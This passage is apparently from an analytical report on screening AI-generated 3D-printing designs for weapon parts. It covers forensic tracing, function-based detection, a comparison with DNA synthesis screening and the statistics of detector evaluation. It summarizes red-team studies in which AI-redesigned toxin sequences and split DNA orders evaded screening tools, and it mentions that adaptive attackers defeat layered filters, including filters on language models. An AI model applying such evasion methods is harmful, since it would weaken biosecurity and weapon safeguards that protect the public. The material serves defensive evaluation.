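Both figures are 7.6% because Li and colleagues report an equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. The examiners and the program did different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a false-match rate about ten times that of human examiners would be a serious weakness in court. The perfect score is encouraging, but it comes from 14 printers, and a larger group would probably include machines that resemble each other more closely.

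The number of candidates matters as much as the error rate. Suppose police seize five printers, one of which made the weapon, and each innocent printer has an independent 7.6% chance of matching. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.076)⁴ = 0.27, or 27%

A search through a register of a million printers at the same rate would produce about 76,000 false matches. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100. Traces can therefore help to choose among a few suspects' machines but can't yet find an unknown owner. Li and colleagues present their system as support for other evidence and assume that the suspect hasn't destroyed the printer. As a remedy, they suggest a database in which owners register their machines and regularly submit new images of printed objects, which would be a large imposition on people who have done nothing wrong.

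A deliberate mark could avoid the false-match problem by encoding a serial number. Many paper printers already do this with tiny yellow dots that identify the machine and record the date and time. Veilleux-Lepage proposes an equivalent for 3D printers and thinks users would find it nearly impossible to remove. That seems optimistic for printers whose owners can replace the built-in software.

Wang, Wang and colleagues take such tampering seriously in *Secure Information Embedding in Forensic 3D Fingerprinting* (2024). They add the mark immediately before physical printing, so that editing the G-code beforehand doesn't remove it, and design it to survive if someone breaks the object and hides some of the pieces. Redundancy makes such survival possible. To store the numbers 3 and 5, for example, a printer could mark several points on the line

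y = 3 + 5x

such as (1, 8), (2, 13), (3, 18) and (4, 23). Any two surviving points determine the line and so recover both numbers. Real codes are more elaborate, and printers sold before the system existed would still produce unmarked objects.

Manufacturers could instead put chemical markers, called taggants, in the plastic. Switzerland has required them in explosives since the 1980s. A taggant in a printed gun would identify the batch of filament, which many customers may have bought, so the police would also need sales records. Veilleux-Lepage doubts that every producer would cooperate, because at least one sponsors influencers in the gun-printing community. Much of the research on marking has a different purpose. *Embedding of taggants in the vat photo-polymerisation additive manufacturing process* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes scattering particles through resin parts and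 recording their positions by X-ray, so that a buyer can tell a genuine part from a counterfeit. This method relies on the manufacturer to make the record, which someone producing an illegal weapon would avoid doing.

### Exclusion, surveillance and open models

Identity checks exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A 15-year-old who designs robot parts may have no suitable identification, and other users may not want to give a design company a copy of their passport. Letting everyone use templates without a check would reduce the problem, and a school could vouch for its pupils. Neither measure would help an adult inventor who works alone, wants to make unusual mechanical parts and prefers to stay anonymous. Supporters of verification have to accept that some such people will lose access.

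The objection about surveillance has a precedent. The yellow dots on paper were introduced to combat counterfeiting and other crimes, and the public learned of them only in 2004. Veilleux-Lepage notes that they are believed to have helped identify Reality Winner, a former intelligence contractor who leaked classified information to the media. He offers this as evidence that marking works, but a critic could cite the same case to show that a tool against counterfeiters can expose a journalist's source. In partial reply, a serial number identifies nobody until someone links it to a buyer, so a law could require a warrant for that step. Access controls can also work without constant monitoring, which the Frontier Model Forum suggests may be better when users handle sensitive information.

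The most damaging objection is that some people can avoid these safeguards. The best open-source image-to-3D models may be about as capable as the commercial ones, and a user who runs one at home needs no account and isn't bound by any template. Veilleux-Lepage adds that rules for printers and filament would probably differ between countries, because their gun and privacy laws differ, and that the gun-printing community adapts quickly to restrictions.

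Supporters of screening can reply that it still stops people who will use a commercial website but won't make the effort to run an open model. This is plausible, although the advantage will shrink as open models become easier to install. Component controls are harder to evade, because a person with a downloaded model and an unmarked printer must still obtain a barrel. A knuckle duster needs no other parts, so investigators would have to rely on tracing, for example through the printer's stored records or the texture it leaves on the plastic.

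## Whether screening can catch a design nobody has seen before

The more often recognition fails, the more society has to rely on identity checks, component controls and tracing. Supporters and critics of recognition disagree most sharply about new designs. Columbia University concedes that its detectors will miss a device that isn't in their catalogue, and critics such as EFF reply that no catalogue can be complete. But a design can be new in several ways, and some kinds of new design are much easier to catch than others.

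### Copies, variants and new designs

Some lunch boxes close with a latch, a springy arm on the lid with a hook at the end that snaps under a ledge on the box. Suppose a screener has this latch in a catalogue.

A disguised copy has the same shape as the original but is stored in a different file. Someone may have rotated the latch or rebuilt its surface from different triangles, but the printed object would be practically identical. A variant works the same way but has a different shape, such as a longer arm or a blunter hook. A new design does the same job in a different way. For example, a bolt that slides through two loops also keeps the lid shut, but it has no arm, hook or ledge.

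| Design | What it shares with the known latch | Exact file fingerprint | Comparison of shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised copy | Shape and way of working | Misses it | Usually catches it |
| Variant | Way of working and general form | Misses it | Depends on the size of the change and the detector's tolerance |
| New design | Only the job it does | Misses it | Misses it, except by luck |

The boundary between a variant and a new design is not sharp, because many small changes can add up to a different design. A neural network trained to recognize a broad class of objects may also catch some uncatalogued designs if they look typical of the class. But if every latch in its training data had a hook, it would be unlikely to flag a sliding bolt.

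AI tools can produce all three. An image-to-3D model given a photograph of a known object will usually make something close to a variant. A language model that writes design code can start from a purpose, such as "keep this lid shut", and may use a mechanism that isn't in the catalogue.

### A test on redesigned proteins

The closest real test comes from biology. Laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a company. The DNA often contains the instructions for a protein, a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and some proteins are toxins.

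Companies therefore screen orders, usually with software that does catalogue matching on strings of letters instead of surfaces. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond sequence similarity* that this software compares each order with a database of known sequences of concern. It flags an order whose best match is one of them and clears the rest.

Quite different protein chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI design tools can propose such chains. The Tech (2025) reports that in 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with David Baker of the University of Washington, used AI to rewrite the sequence of one toxin. They submitted the rewritten sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening.

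Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues later published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), in *Science*. According to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), they used three open-source design models to produce 76,080 altered sequences from 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. Four developers of screening software ran their tools on the sequences, revised the tools with the team's help and ran them again. The team made none of the proteins, but estimated which were likely to work by using another AI program to predict how each would fold.

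| Sequences counted | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Original proteins | Nearly all |
| Altered sequences, one weak tool, before revision | About 23% |
| Altered sequences, average of the tools, after revision | About 72% |
| Altered sequences more likely to work, average of the tools, after revision | 97% |

The first row comes from Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The next two come from eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. The 72% appears to cover all the altered sequences. The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

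The revised tools missed 3% of the altered sequences that were predicted to be more likely to work, though press reports often give the figure as 3% of all altered sequences. If the predictions are right, the 3% figure is more useful than the rate for all the sequences, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. But the tools missed far more of the sequences that the team set aside, and some of those could also be dangerous if the predictions are poor.

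A miss rate of 3% also means different things in different places. Suppose someone submits 20 working variants, and each has an independent 3% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46, or 46%

On average, though, the company would also see about 19 flagged orders from the same customer, which should prompt at least a phone call. An AI design service that records refusals has the same advantage, but a detector running on someone's own computer doesn't, because nobody else sees the failed attempts.

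All 76,080 sequences were variants in the sense used for the latch, since each started from a known protein and aimed to keep its shape. The study is good evidence that developers can extend a catalogue-based tool to variants that look very different from the original. It provides much less evidence about proteins designed from scratch.

### How far resemblance stretches

A customer might also order DNA in short pieces, which give the software less to compare. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested the revised tools on such pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 pieces between 25 and 200 letters long, and cut up 1,036 harmless sequences the same way. A sequence counted as caught if a tool flagged at least one of its pieces.

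They scored each tool with Matthews' correlation coefficient, which takes account of misses and false alarms together. If *TP* is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flags, *FN* the number it misses, *FP* the number of harmless ones it flags and *TN* the number it passes, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that guesses scores about 0. For example, a tool that catches 90 of 100 dangerous sequences and wrongly flags 20 of 100 harmless ones scores

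(90 × 80 − 20 × 10) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90) = 0.70

Two of the four tools did about as well on pieces of around 50 letters as on whole sequences. The third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both improved. At 50 letters, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a favourable sample, because the team used only altered sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole. The experiment therefore shows whether cutting up a detectable variant hides it, but not how the tools handle the variants they had already missed.

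Every tool flagged fewer individual pieces as their resemblance to the natural protein fell. The revised tools could flag pieces with less resemblance than before, but they still needed some. Wittmann and colleagues expect that if AI tools can one day design working proteins with minimal similarity to natural ones, existing screening software "will be rendered ineffective".

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, made altered versions of harmless proteins and measured whether they still worked. Many of the designs had the right predicted shape, but that didn't guarantee they kept the original's activity. The researchers concluded that current tools can't reliably rewrite a given protein so that it both works and evades screening.

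The word "reliably" matters because some individual designs have succeeded. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a working fluorescent protein, designed by an AI model, whose sequence is only 58% identical to that of its closest known relative. This protein is harmless, but it shows that a protein's function can survive large changes to its sequence.

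### Where solid objects differ from proteins

Chan and colleagues argue that AI redesign, split orders and overcrowded databases all defeat DNA screening because the software looks for similarity to known hazards instead of harmful function. As databases fill up with relatives of dangerous sequences, a close match becomes less informative. Shape screening shares this basic weakness, and toy guns make a close match less informative there too.

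Similarity can also raise false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an evaluation of BLAST, a standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of the results wrongly indicated a pathogen or toxin. As with shapes, making the program more tolerant would probably cause more of these errors.

The comparison with proteins fails in four ways, and three of them make objects harder to screen. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 10¹¹ protein sequences can perform even a simple binding task, and they argue that the constraints that make working proteins rare also make them predictable. Solid objects are much less constrained. Almost any rigid lump will hold a door open, and a lunch box can close with a hook, a bolt, a magnet or a screw thread. A designer who wants to avoid a known shape therefore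 has many more alternatives.

Trial and error is also easier with printed parts than with proteins. Ikonomova and colleagues found that testing redesigned proteins takes considerable time, skill and money, so it is an obstacle that many AI designs fail. Someone who prints a bad latch finds out within hours and can change the file. Most DNA orders still go through a company, although AIChE notes that screening is voluntary and that some laboratories can buy machines to make their own DNA. By contrast, consumer printers are already in people's homes.

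The remaining difference makes objects easier to screen than DNA. A slicer already has the object's shape, whereas DNA software has only a string of letters and must predict the protein's shape before it can work out what the protein does. Engineers have also understood hooks, levers and springs for centuries. If a program could work out what an object does from its shape, it might not need a catalogue of shapes.

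### Judging an object by what it could do

Function-based screening tries to catch designs nobody has seen before. For DNA, Abel and colleagues define it as flagging sequences whose predicted properties indicate a capacity for harm, whether or not they resemble anything known. They make the task manageable by requiring a program to decide only whether it can confidently rule out one specified harmful function, rather than work out everything a protein does. If it can't, because the function seems likely or the evidence is too weak, a person reviews the order.

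The same approach works on the lunch box. The screener first has to define a latch without mentioning hooks or bolts. One definition is that the lid stays shut against a pull of 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, when the object is in one position, and comes free when a person moves the object by hand into another.

The program then looks for pieces that could fit together. It finds a hook 2 mm deep on the lid and a ledge of about the same depth on the box, and places the hook under the ledge. Next it tries to move the lid in every direction. The ledge blocks the hook from rising, but the lid comes free if the arm bends outwards by 2 mm.

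Whether a person could bend the arm depends on its stiffness. For a straight arm fixed at one end, the force needed at the tip is

F = E × w × t³ × y / (4 × L³)

where *E* is the stiffness of the material, *w* the arm's width, *t* its thickness, *L* its length and *y* the distance that the tip has to move. Suppose the plastic has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per square millimetre and the arm is 10 mm wide, 2 mm thick and 20 mm long. Then

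F = 2,000 × 10 × 8 × 2 / (4 × 8,000) = 10 newtons

That is an easy push for a thumb. The program also has to check that the arm won't snap. The greatest stretch in the plastic is

3 × t × y / (2 × L²) = 3 × 2 × 2 / (2 × 400) = 0.015, or 1.5%

If the plastic can stretch by 2% without damage, the arm survives. A pull of 5 newtons spread over the hook's 20 mm² contact area is also far too weak to crush the hook. The program therefore labels the object a possible latch.

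The sliding bolt also meets this definition. Nothing has to bend, and the loops can separate only when the bolt is pulled out. A detector that compared shapes would not link the two designs, but the function check finds both. Antivirus software changed in a similar way when it began to examine what a program does as well as what its file looks like. It can run a suspicious program in a sealed environment, and the equivalent for a mesh is a simulation like this one.

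### Why function is hard to read from a file

The latch was easy to analyze because the file contained both halves and the calculation assumed a material. If the same latch is printed at twice the size, *w*, *t*, *y* and *L* all double and the opening force rises fourfold, to 40 newtons. In a rubbery material with a hundredth of the stiffness, the original latch would open at 0.1 newtons and might not keep the lid shut. A slicer has the final size and usually the selected plastic, but the user can load a different one.

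An AI-made mesh may have smoothed surfaces that don't quite fit, but a few minutes of filing could correct them. The program should therefore check whether the object could work after light finishing, though this will also flag many more harmless objects.

A function may also depend on several parts fitted together. If the user prints the lid on Monday and the box on Thursday, neither job contains a latch. A program could store past jobs and test them in combination, but 200 stored parts form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. DNA companies face the same problem with split orders. Abel and colleagues suggest analysing related orders as a group to predict what they would make together, and Chan and colleagues would extend this by having companies share records. For home printing, either measure would mean keeping a history of everything a person prints.

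Parts that don't appear in any file are even harder to account for. Many latches need a metal spring or a magnet from a shop. If the program assumes that the user will add nothing, it will pass a latch that lacks only its spring. If it assumes that the user might add anything, almost every object with a hole in it could be part of a latch. The screener has to list likely additions, and that list may affect the error rates more than the quality of the simulation does.

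Some functions are too common to prohibit. A lunch box, a seat belt and a mousetrap all hold something and then release it. The definition of a prohibited function therefore has to name what the object acts on, as Abel and colleagues do when they propose a detector for toxins that attack one particular molecule in the cell. A screener could similarly test whether a part fits and operates one particular product. This would suit parts that are dangerous because of what they fit, provided the screener has an accurate digital model of the product. It would not help with plain tubes, because two identical tubes can do the same things.

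Narrow checks also add up. Suppose a service runs 50 of them, each for a different prohibited function, and each wrongly flags one harmless design in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless designs that at least one check flags is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

Abel and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest moving eventually to models that predict several properties at once.

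A rate of 5% would be far too high for automatic blocking but might be tolerable if a flag only sends the design to a person. With a million harmless requests a year, reviewers would see about 49,000 designs. At five minutes each, that is roughly 4,100 hours, or two full-time jobs, compared with about 40 for a service whose staff approve every new file. Reviewers would still have to judge unfamiliar mechanisms correctly, and five minutes may not be enough.

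### Early results on function

Biologists have begun to measure how well software recognises a sequence's function. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, a short report written with the research group Apart Research, Amanfu tested AI models on 4,060 toxin and harmless sequences. Amanfu kept close relatives of the test sequences out of the training data, so the models couldn't succeed just by remembering a near match. Two models combined caught 85.8% of the toxins with a 1% false-alarm rate, while one of them alone caught 72%.

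That is promising for a task where simple lookup fails, but it falls far short of Columbia University's goal of one miss in 1,000. The report also does not appear to have been peer reviewed. Others are building the tools for better tests. Mathew (2025), in *Function-aware biosecurity screening*, describes a benchmark that combines vetted public data on toxins and harmless proteins. Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody yet had a function-prediction system ready for operational use.

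Work on solid objects is at an earlier stage. Mallis and colleagues had a language model write small test programs that can check whether a design meets stated geometric requirements. This is one part of a function check, but the study covered ordinary design requests, not weapon screening. Neither this work nor Print&Go's unproven claim about new gun designs shows how often software would recognise a weapon part that works in an unfamiliar way.

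Researchers could start testing whether screening catches unfamiliar designs safely by using harmless objects. Ikonomova and colleagues used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and an engineer could do the same with latches. A test collection might include hooks, bolts, magnets and screw threads, together with objects that look like latches but don't hold. The developers would train the program on some of these mechanisms and test it on the rest. Because the designs are harmless, they wouldn't need to be kept secret, and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

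## What tests of these systems can and cannot show

Two tests of shape detectors appear to contradict each other. Columbia University reported almost no errors for its geometric signature, but the better shape detectors in Liu and colleagues' study had F1 scores of only 0.7 to 0.8.

The choice of measure explains little of this gap, because Columbia's detector missed only two of about 4,000 dangerous shapes and raised no false alarms, an F1 of about 0.9997. Better software explains little of it either, because both teams tested PointNet, and it did far better in Columbia's test. Columbia's larger training set, about 8,600 shapes against 1,200, probably helped, but the two teams also gave their detectors very different tasks.

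### Why the scores differ

Columbia's detectors looked for altered copies of known devices, while Liu and colleagues' had to recognise broad classes of dangerous objects and distinguish them from look-alikes, which made up 200 of the 1,000 harmless objects in their test. The share of look-alikes in a test can greatly change a detector's false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector never blocks an ordinary object but wrongly blocks 32.7% of look-alikes, the rate for Liu and colleagues' best detector. Its false-alarm rate would be zero in a test with no look-alikes, 6.5% in a test where 200 of 1,000 harmless objects were look-alikes, and 32.7% in a test with only look-alikes.

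A detector can also get a good score by learning where the files came from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* with two programs that detect malicious Android apps. They first combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Then they kept the harmless apps and replaced the malicious ones with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one program and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. One of the five most useful clues that an app was harmless was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

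Liu and colleagues' test may have a similar weakness. AI models made all the dangerous meshes and apparently the look-alikes too, but the 800 ordinary objects came from Objaverse, an existing collection of 3D models. A detector that had only learned to recognise the smooth surfaces of AI-made meshes would let most of the ordinary objects through and block many look-alikes, which is roughly what the best detector did. Nobody has tested this explanation. To check it, researchers could have the same AI models make several hundred mugs and shelf brackets, then count how many the detector blocks.

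Columbia's dangerous and harmless shapes also came from different collections, so its neural networks could have learned a similar shortcut. The geometric signature is less prone to this problem because it compares each shape with known devices and doesn't learn from the harmless collection.

### What a clean result proves

Columbia's geometric signature raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless shapes, but its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. Surgeons face the same uncertainty when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple rule for such cases. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, then with 95% confidence

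true rate ≤ 3/n

For 1,000 harmless shapes, the limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

The 3 comes from working out how bad a detector could be and still get a clean result by luck. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless designs, the chance that it passes *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the chance of a clean result on 1,000 designs is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, or 5%

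A worse detector would have an even smaller chance, so the test makes rates above 0.3% implausible. It can't distinguish a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.001%.

Columbia aims for a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. By the same rule, the lab would have to test about 30,000 harmless designs without a false alarm to show that it had met this target. That is 30 times as many as it used, which agrees with its estimate that it needs a collection 10 to 100 times larger. Any false alarm during the test would increase the number of designs required.

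| Errors during the test | Harmless designs needed to show a false-alarm rate below 0.01% | Dangerous designs needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6,300 |

The test hasn't shown that the geometric signature meets the 0.1% target for misses either. The signature missed two of the 4,000 dangerous shapes, so its true miss rate could be as high as 0.16%, even if all the shapes were independent.

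A detector's true false-alarm rate has to be well below the target for it to pass such a test reliably. If the true rate is 0.01%, the detector will raise three false alarms on average in 30,000 designs, and it has only a 5% chance of raising none. If the true rate is 0.001%, the chance of raising none rises to 74%.

The main difficulty is collecting the designs, because somebody has to confirm that each one is harmless. Any weapon parts mislabelled as harmless would count as false alarms when the detector flagged them. The collection also needs to resemble what users upload. A limit on the false-alarm rate calculated from mugs and gears does not apply to costume props, so a random sample of a file-sharing site's uploads would be better evidence than 30,000 objects chosen because they were easy to collect.

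### Altered copies and whole designs

Columbia's 4,000 dangerous test shapes are a smaller sample than they appear, because they came from only 28 devices. That is about 143 copies of each, and a detector that recognises one copy of a device will probably recognise most of the others. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent cases would provide the same amount of information:

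effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *n* is the number of shapes, *m* is the number of copies per device, and ρ measures how closely the results for copies of one device agree. If ρ is 0, the results for copies of a device agree no more than those for unrelated shapes, so all 4,000 shapes count. If ρ is 1, the detector always catches either every copy of a device or none, and the effective number is 28. Even a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 263. Columbia hasn't published a value for ρ, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence the 4,000 shapes provide.

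Copies also affect what the test measures. The lab doesn't say whether it kept all the copies of any device out of the training data. If it divided the shapes at random, copies of practically every device ended up in both the training and test data. That split is reasonable for testing whether a detector recognises disguised versions of known devices, which is all Columbia claims, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the detector would recognise a new, 29th device.

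*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes the same problem in medicine. If scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, the program can do well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. A survey it cites found that this and other leaks of test information into training affected hundreds of papers across 17 fields.

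Liu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split their collection into five parts, trained a detector on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. Their 500 dangerous meshes came from at most 114 original pictures, so some objects must have appeared in several versions. The team doesn't say whether it kept all versions of an object in the same part. If it didn't, even the F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8 are probably higher than the detectors would get on objects that weren't in their training data.

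To measure how well a detector handles new designs, testers should keep whole designs out of the training data. With Columbia's collection, they would remove one device and all its copies, train the detector on the other 27, and test it on the device they removed. They would do this once for each of the 28 devices. They should remove designs adapted from one another as a group, because otherwise a near-copy of the test device could remain in the training data.

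Arp and colleagues also recommend accounting for time, so testers could train a detector on designs published before a certain date and test it on later ones. This resembles real use, because developers can't train a detector on future designs.

Holding out whole designs makes the sample much smaller. If a detector caught all 28 devices in this test, its true miss rate on new devices could still be about 10%. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different designs with no misses. In 2023, Schaufelbühl and colleagues found just over 1,000 distinct firearm designs of all types, and even if a detector caught 1,000 designs without a miss, its true miss rate could still be 0.3%. Testers may therefore be unable to show that a detector meets Columbia's target for unfamiliar firearm designs, however good it is.

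### When almost every design is harmless

Error rates from a test can mislead in another way, because dangerous designs are much rarer in real use. About 80% of Columbia's test shapes were dangerous. Suppose instead that a site receives 10 million designs, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and that its detector misses 0.1% of the dangerous ones. It correctly flags 999 designs. The number of harmless designs it flags depends almost entirely on its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right is

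correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms)

| False-alarm rate | Harmless designs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Review time at five minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 50% | 170 hours |
| 0.3% | 30,000 | 3% | 2,600 hours |
| 11% | 1,100,000 | 0.1% | 92,000 hours |

Columbia's target is a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but its test, which produced no false alarms, is consistent with a rate as high as 0.3%. The published result could therefore come from a useful detector or from one whose flags are wrong 97% of the time. The 11% figure comes from the full set of safeguards in Liu and colleagues' study. A real service might do better if fewer of its customers asked for look-alikes.

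The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many dangerous designs a site receives, and nobody knows that number for a real site. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 9% of flags are correct if 100 of the 10 million designs are dangerous, half if 1,000 are, and about 91% if 10,000 are. The miss rate affects this share much less. Raising the miss rate from 0.1% to 20% in the original example would reduce the share of correct flags only from 50% to 44%, although it would let 199 more dangerous designs through.

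Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log entries a day. Two break-ins a day affect ten entries each, so 20 entries are suspicious. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless entries, about a third of its alarms will be false. If it flags 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms will be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such low false-alarm rates while still catching most break-ins. He also expected security staff to learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

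*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma for a company: acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. One compromise is to wait for further evidence. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is submitting only dangerous designs, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. After one flag, the chance that the customer is dangerous is about 3%. After two flags in a row, it rises to about 92% if the errors are independent. But someone who prints costume props will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, so a second flag on a similar design adds much less evidence than it would if the errors were independent. Waiting also lets the first flagged design through.

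Two detectors with the same high AUC can perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. One detector might score 1% of harmless designs above every dangerous design and rank the rest correctly. Its AUC would be 0.99, but it couldn't catch any dangerous designs without also flagging that 1% of harmless ones. Another might score 1% of dangerous designs below every harmless design and rank the rest correctly. Its AUC would also be 0.99, but it could catch 99% of dangerous designs with no false alarms. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the AUC only over the range of false-alarm rates that an operator could tolerate. For a public design site, that range might end at 0.01%.

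### Layers that fail together

Combining several detectors helps less when they miss the same designs. Three checks that each miss 20% of dangerous designs would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent. But if 5% of dangerous designs escaped every check for a common reason, such as belonging to a category that nobody included in the training data, the three together would miss at least 5%.

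Each check still misses 20% overall, so it must miss 15 percentage points' worth of designs among the other 95%. That is a miss rate of 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%, on those designs. If the checks fail independently there, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ = 0.054, or 5.4%

This is nearly seven times the figure for independent checks, even though each check performs just as well as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot and the same 20% miss rate would reduce the combined rate only to about 5.1%. Adding instead a check that missed half of all designs, but whose errors were independent of the others', would reduce it to 2.7%. A service that already has three similar filters should look for a different kind of check before paying for a better version of the same one.

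Checks can fail together even without a complete blind spot. Suppose half of dangerous designs are easy to recognise and each check misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each check misses 35%. The average miss rate is again 20%. Within each half the checks fail independently, but the share that gets past all three is

(0.05³ + 0.35³) / 2 = 0.0215, or 2.15%

The designs that defeat one check are disproportionately the hard ones, so they're also more likely to defeat the next.

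In a well-known 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson found this kind of shared failure in ordinary software. Engineers had proposed making critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs run together, and the system accepts the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs, and the experiment tested whether they do.

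Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the answers with those of a program they had already checked thoroughly.

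Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. At least three programs failed on 704 of those tests, and eight failed on two of them.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs, and the shared faults affected programs from both universities.

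Proponents of N-version programming disputed the work, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered one problem and fairly short programs, written mostly by people with little professional experience. In the original paper, the researchers had concluded only that several versions may be less reliable together than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless.

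*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a difference between hardware and software that also applies to detectors. Spare physical parts help a great deal because they tend to wear out independently. In software, the same input triggers a design fault every time. If two detectors both mistake a certain restricted key for a bottle opener, running both again won't help.

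The three safeguards that Liu and colleagues combined may all miss the same dangerous objects. The team trained the picture filter, the retrained generator and the shape filter on examples from the same list of dangerous categories, which it acknowledges is incomplete, so an object outside those categories might get past all three. Disguised pictures may be another shared weakness, because they caused trouble for both the picture filter and the retrained generator. The combined result of under 1% is good evidence for objects like those in the test, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would make up for one another's failures on other objects.

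*Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) says that cheap AI-written code has renewed interest in N-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same task and their outputs are compared. A design service might likewise ask several AI models to judge each request. Models from different companies could still make the same mistakes if they learned from much the same material, so the service would need to measure how often they misjudge the same requests.

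Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software, and that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at those rates. Screening has a less strict target of one miss in 1,000. If testers can gather enough designs, they can measure the complete system's miss rate directly rather than multiplying the miss rates of its parts.

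### People who adapt to the filter

A miss rate measured on a fixed collection of designs is an average over those designs. Someone who wants a weapon part can choose an unusual design, see what the service rejects and try again. Arp and colleagues therefore say that security tests should usually assume an adaptive adversary, a person who studies the system and looks for its weaknesses. They consider such testing mandatory and recommend giving the testers full knowledge of the system where possible. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker would have this knowledge of Columbia's detectors, because the lab has published its code.

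Neither shape-detection study went that far. The Columbia study didn't describe any attempt to redesign its disguises after seeing which ones worked. Liu and colleagues tested their picture filter against attacks they had developed on a separate stand-in filter, which imitates an outsider who can't examine the real one. This test probably underestimates what someone could do with a copy of the filter, or with enough time to keep submitting pictures and learn from the responses.

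Such gaps are common in computer security. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences and found that more than half had at least partly neglected attacks on the machine-learning system itself. Every paper had at least three of the ten problems they looked for. All 49 authors who answered the team's survey agreed that at least one of the problems might affect their own paper. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to researchers planning new experiments.

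Layered filters on language models have also failed when testers tried to defeat them. Testers of weapon screening could report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, but withhold the changes that worked. They could also give the results after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, since a filter that stops a casual user may not stop someone who spends a week on it. An AI service could use these results to decide how many refused requests to allow before it suspends an account.

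### What a sound evaluation would report

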